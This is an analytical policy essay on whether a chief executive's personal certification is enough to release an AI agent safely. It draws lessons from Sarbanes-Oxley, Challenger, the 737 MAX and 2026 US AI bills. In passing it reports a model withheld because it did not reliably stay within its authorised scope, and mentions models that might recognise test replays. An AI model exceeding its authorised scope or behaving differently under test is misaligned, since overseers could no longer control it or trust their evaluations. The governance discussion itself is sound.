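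In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was the least disruptive of the withdrawals, since no customers depended on the model yet. But OpenAI both ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders don't know what result would have been good enough. Grande (2026) reported for Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules on advanced AI. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, unless someone else has the authority to keep the system switched off.

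## Judging whether a personal signature is enough

The certificate for the hypothetical office agent ends with the chief executive's signature. The tests, the safeguards and the limit of 270,000 tasks a day could exist without it. The signature makes the agent safer only if having to sign, and to answer for a false statement, changes what the chief executive does before release.

### What a signatory can add

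People who must answer for a statement have good reason to ask for evidence before they sign it. If a chief executive must swear that they have read the log of discarded test runs, they must first ask for the log, and the engineers must then produce one.

A signatory cannot know the agent's true failure rate, but can know what the testers did, what upper bound on that rate their results support, and which doubts remain. A more serious problem is that the threat of punishment can discourage executives from asking questions, because if the law punishes them only for what they knew, they are safest knowing very little. The declaration should therefore list the documents the signatory has read, so that an executive who had read none of them would have to lie to sign it.

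A signed certificate also records the uncertainty before anyone knows how the release will turn out. An opinion article in Accounting Today similarly recommends that AI companies log their choices of training data as they make them, because records reconstructed later are less reliable. Company lawyers might prefer a vague warning that AI can make mistakes, but a rule that requires numbers makes it harder to give only that. Customers can compare an estimate such as "up to ten failures a year if the model recognised the replays" with what happens.

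When one person signs, nobody can say afterwards that a committee decided. But the person who takes the blame may have had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argued in 2019 that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and its maker. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but found no basis for charging Uber, although the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The risk of blaming someone who had little control is another reason to choose a signatory who controls the budget and the release date.

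The chief executive has that control but also gains from the release. Suppose releasing the agent is worth $10 million to the executive and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost them $50 million in fines and lost income. The expected loss is $500,000, a twentieth of the gain. For the expected loss to equal the gain, the penalty would have to be $1 billion, which very few executives could pay.

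Punishing false statements works better, because an auditor can discover one without waiting for a disaster. If an auditor has a 30 percent chance of finding a test result that the executive concealed, the same $50 million penalty has an expected cost of $15 million. An executive who thinks only about money would then disclose the result.

A required signature also makes a refusal visible, at least inside the company. The company could then find someone more willing to sign, so its rules should require it to report the refusal to the board and the outside assessor before anyone else may sign.

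A signatory can go to prison or lose a fortune after a catastrophe, but neither would compensate thousands of victims. The case for relying on a signature is therefore much weaker when the worst plausible failure is very large.

### What happened when executives had to sign

In June 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 945 companies to vouch for their latest reports. According to *SEC orders CEOs, CFOs to certify accuracy of annual reports*, they had to do so in writing, under oath and for publication, and were personally liable for false statements. About a month later, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made regular certification a permanent requirement, with up to 20 years in prison for executives who wilfully certify false reports.

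The SEC's order created a natural experiment by giving 688 large companies the same deadline of 14 August. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no unusual share price movements around that date, either for companies that certified or for those that did not. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007).

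*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached a different conclusion about the same order, finding that companies' shares rose more than expected, on average, when their executives certified. Results for the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order may explain the conflict. Their shares gained an extra 0.3 to 0.6 percent on the day they certified, mostly at banks that certified early, and the gains were related to how hard a bank's business was for outsiders to judge. Investors may learn little from a sworn statement about a company they already understand, but more from one about an opaque company. If so, sworn statements from AI developers could be informative, because their customers can see very little of the evidence.

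Investors also had to consider the cost of lawsuits. In *Equity value implications of the SEC Exchange Act Rule 13a-14*, Garg, Naiker and Navissi (2012) studied companies in industries that often face class actions. These companies' shares did worse than expected around 12 June, when the SEC proposed a permanent certification rule, but better than expected around the later order.

Share prices measure what investors believed, so these studies cannot show whether the accounts became more honest. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined that question more directly by comparing companies' accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After the Act, managers manipulated profits less through accounting estimates but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Many other rules changed at the same time, so certification may not have caused either shift. An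 AI company might respond similarly, by improving whatever the certificate measures and taking more risk elsewhere.

The fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company, shows how much pressure a signatory can face. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, knew the accounts were false and at first refused to certify them in August 2002, but he gave in and signed. He went to prosecutors the following year and later went to prison for his part in the fraud. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the new certification law, and a jury acquitted him. The requirement to sign may have helped expose the fraud, but only after Smith had signed.

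*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, proposes personal certification for AI along with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It argues that AI companies report on their own products under the same bad incentives that caused the accounting scandals behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The comparison works better for a developer's test records than for its predictions of future failures, because an auditor can check past revenue against bank records but has no records to check those predictions against.

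### What Britain learned from its bankers

Britain introduced a broader kind of personal accountability after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2016, its Senior Managers Regime has required banks to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

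The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group of British banks outside the regime. The survey shows firms accepted the rules, but not that banks became less likely to fail.

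TSB's decision to move its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018 closely resembles the decision to release an AI system. After the move, many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not made sure the bank had enough evidence for its supplier's assurances that the supplier was ready. The fine rightly punished him for poor checking rather than for the failure itself, but it came five years after the launch and was about one six-hundredth of the bank's.

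### How well experts judge rare risks

Even an honest and careful signatory may be wrong about how likely a failure is. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke reported that seven prominent soil engineers had predicted how much higher a test embankment could rise before it collapsed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been accurate and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of that result would have been 1 in 128.

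When American weather forecasters give a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. They make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who certifies that an agent will fail no more than once a year gets almost no feedback of this kind.

Experts may disagree widely about risks that nobody has experienced. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. A company that wanted a reassuring signature could therefore choose someone from the more optimistic group who would sign honestly.

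A person's role can also influence their estimate of risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while the managers, who signed off on flights, put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been 39 percent on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'.

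### The fax that approved Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections.

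NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed and faxed it. Thiokol acknowledged in the fax that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier launch and that more gas might get past the first seal, but called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

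The data were more informative than the fax suggested. NASA had recovered boosters from 23 flights. All four launches below 65 degrees had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had not mattered, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. But much of that evening's discussion concerned the flights with damage, and because one of those had launched at 75 degrees, temperature seemed to make little difference.

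Kilminster's signature probably affected the launch. A senior NASA engineer had said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice, so if everyone at Thiokol had refused to sign, the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground that morning. But the underlying danger existed before he signed. NASA and Thiokol had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals, and NASA had repeatedly waived its own formal restriction on flying with the problem.

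Both safeguards that people expect from a signature were present. The fax put some of the uncertainty in writing, and the people around McDonald saw him refuse to sign. But neither the fax nor news of his refusal reached the senior officials who made the final decision. They did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and the fax did not mention it. NASA's current rule that a formal dissent must go to more senior management addresses this failure.

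### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. A 2020 House transportation committee investigation reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and later 79 of 91. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39 percent of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

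The software that pushed the nose down in both 737 MAX crashes relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. According to the committee, some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. Boeing also greatly increased how far the software could move the tail, and important FAA officials did not know about the change.

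The employees' signatures allowed the FAA to rely on safety assessments without seeing their weaknesses, although the signatures did not create the faulty design. The FAA itself then approved the aircraft in March 2017, so both public licensing and delegated signatures failed.

The decision to let the aircraft keep flying was at least as serious. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and waited for Boeing to correct the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

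Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors took only one person to trial, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA about the software. Executives had set the schedule and budget, but no senior executive went on trial. This is close to what Elish described, except that the jury acquitted Forkner, the person in the crumple zone.

### Alternatives to relying on a signature

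A public authority loses no revenue by refusing a licence, and it can keep a system off the market even when the company wants to release it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a safety regime is inadequate if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. But most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an authority may depend on the developer for its information, as the FAA did.

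The United States had something close to licensing in June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July. *What Should Be Done* adds that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. It also objects that the administration dismissed a new head of its testing centre within days of hiring him and put other staff on a stop-work order. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI (2026) instead wants minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks. An official who refuses every model provides some safety but gives developers no reason to produce better evidence.

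Accredited assessors can examine a system in more detail than most officials or chief executives have time to, but they too depend partly on the developer's honesty.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which works fairly well for a deleted archive or a data breach. It works badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its average loss is at most $20 million a year. It would save money by rejecting a safeguard that cost $100 million a year and removed the whole risk.

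An insurer would have its own reasons to ask for evidence, and could charge a developer more for a weak safety case. But insurers set prices from past claims, and rare failures leave few. One flaw could also affect every customer of a model at once. US nuclear operators face a similar problem and combine private insurance with a shared industry fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, which would cover most accidents but not the worst.

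Refusing deployment until the evidence improves is the only option that avoids the risk entirely. It has the smallest downside when the developer could settle the main doubt in a few months. The certifier can refuse 97 percent of the office agent's planned volume and still learn from the rest, but no small release of a model that might help someone start an epidemic would be safe enough to learn from.

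These options work best together. Liability suits common harms, assessors can check the evidence, and a public authority can stop a release that the company wants. A signature can make one person responsible for the honesty of the evidence used in all three.

### What Congress might require

Three detailed federal proposals from 2026 combine these options differently.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this applies to companies with annual revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that somewhat smaller developers would need only an auditor to confirm that they follow their own published framework. Only the largest would have someone judge whether the framework is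 good enough.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports on a draft that Anthropic was circulating in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a catastrophe listed in the draft would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* notes that no other agency could stop the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

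The draft also seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June. Quartz (2026) listed four catastrophic risks in that framework, including AI that speeds up AI development. The draft's reported grounds for halting a model cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

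| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer or model | Licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators | CAISI before release, and certified assessors periodically |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a final finding, with renewals | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Only the developer |
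| Grounds for stopping it | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| State laws on the same risks | Blocks new obligations | Overrides some | Overrides them |

In a critique written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the "mandatory" evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint is close to advisory in practice. The rule on missed deadlines makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan would match CAISI's funding to its workload or give it a limited extension. She also objects to developers paying their own auditors, and suggests that government staff could do the work, since there are only about five frontier developers. The blueprint would preserve liability for severe harms, but Khan argues that liability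 cannot undo a catastrophe.

She is also concerned about timing. Some state laws already apply, but the federal methods for measuring loss of control do not yet exist. If Congress overrode the state laws before those methods existed, there could be years when neither set of rules worked.

None of the three would cover the office agent's usual failures, because deleting an archive would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" also creates a problem for rare failures. If a model had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a billion-dollar cyberattack, few judges would call the attack imminent, although most people would want someone to examine the risk. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having verifiers continuously judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard doesn't specify a failure rate, so two verifiers could reach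 opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

The proposals also rely little on personal signatures. Under OpenAI's blueprint, "companies" would explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and under an earlier transparency proposal from Anthropic, the company would have certified that it followed its own safety framework. By contrast, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless the bill distinguishes those who give orders from those who follow them, prosecutors may find it easiest to charge the engineer who carried out the order.

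### Whether vetting protects the biggest companies

Supporters of mandatory vetting argue that companies cannot fairly judge risks that fall on everyone else. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. A binding rule also lets a cautious executive delay a release without losing customers to a rival that skipped the checks.

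Critics suspect that large developers are writing rules to suit themselves. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete at the frontier. If a yearly assessment cost $20 million, it would add 2 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but only 0.2 percent to the costs of one that spends $10 billion. Large companies can also shape the tests, because they employ most of the experts. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI's president personally funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules, while the company supports some state bills in California.

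The proposals limit the risk of protecting incumbents by exempting smaller developers. TechCentral reports that Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body would also exempt start-ups, and would initially ask frontier developers to share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. But an exempt company could still build a dangerous model. It would be better to decide which models need vetting by what they can do, and to pay for a newcomer's first assessments with public money. Incumbents should not control the tests, but the risk of protecting them is a poor reason to have none.

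In early December 2026, none of these proposals was law. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 56 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto by President Trump, who prefers self-policing, would take 67. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

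### Six tests for a signature

Until Congress acts, most decisions to release an AI system in the United States will depend largely on the judgment of someone inside the company. Customers, boards and regulators can ask six questions about that person's signature.

| Test | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Does the signatory, or someone who must also sign, lose nothing by refusing? | Every signatory's bonus depends on the release |
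| Access | Has the signatory seen the original results, including discarded runs? | The statement covers only what staff presented in a briefing |
| Competence | Can the signatory explain the main doubts and find a deliberate flaw in the safety case? | Someone else has to answer every question |
| Power to refuse | Does a refusal stop the release? | The company can simply ask another manager |
| Protected dissent | Do objections reach the final decision-maker in the objector's own words? | The certificate says that "the team" agreed |
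| Real consequences | Can someone outside the company discover and punish a false statement? | The only penalty is embarrassment |

Kilminster's signature on the Challenger fax was not enough because the fax left out the engineers' objections. The signatures of the Boeing employees who signed for the FAA were not enough because those employees lacked independence. The company signatures on the White House accord are also not enough, since the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

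The chief executive who signs for the office agent would rate well on access, having read the log of discarded runs, and on power to refuse. The executive would rate less well on independence, so the outside assessor can also suspend the certificate. This arrangement may be enough for an agent that handles 270,000 tasks a day, when the expected harm is about one serious incident a year and the developer can stop the agent quickly. It would not be enough for a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people. A public authority with the power to refuse deployment should make the decision for such a model, and the executive's signature should only vouch for the evidence.

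Whether signatories have the power to refuse is the hardest test to check from outside. A long record of approvals could mean that every system was good or that nobody dared to object, as critics say of the nuclear laboratories' annual letters. Companies should publish how often signatories refused or demanded changes, and what happened to them afterwards. After McDonald told investigators how Thiokol had approved the launch, the company took away most of his responsibilities. It put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints only after members of Congress intervened.
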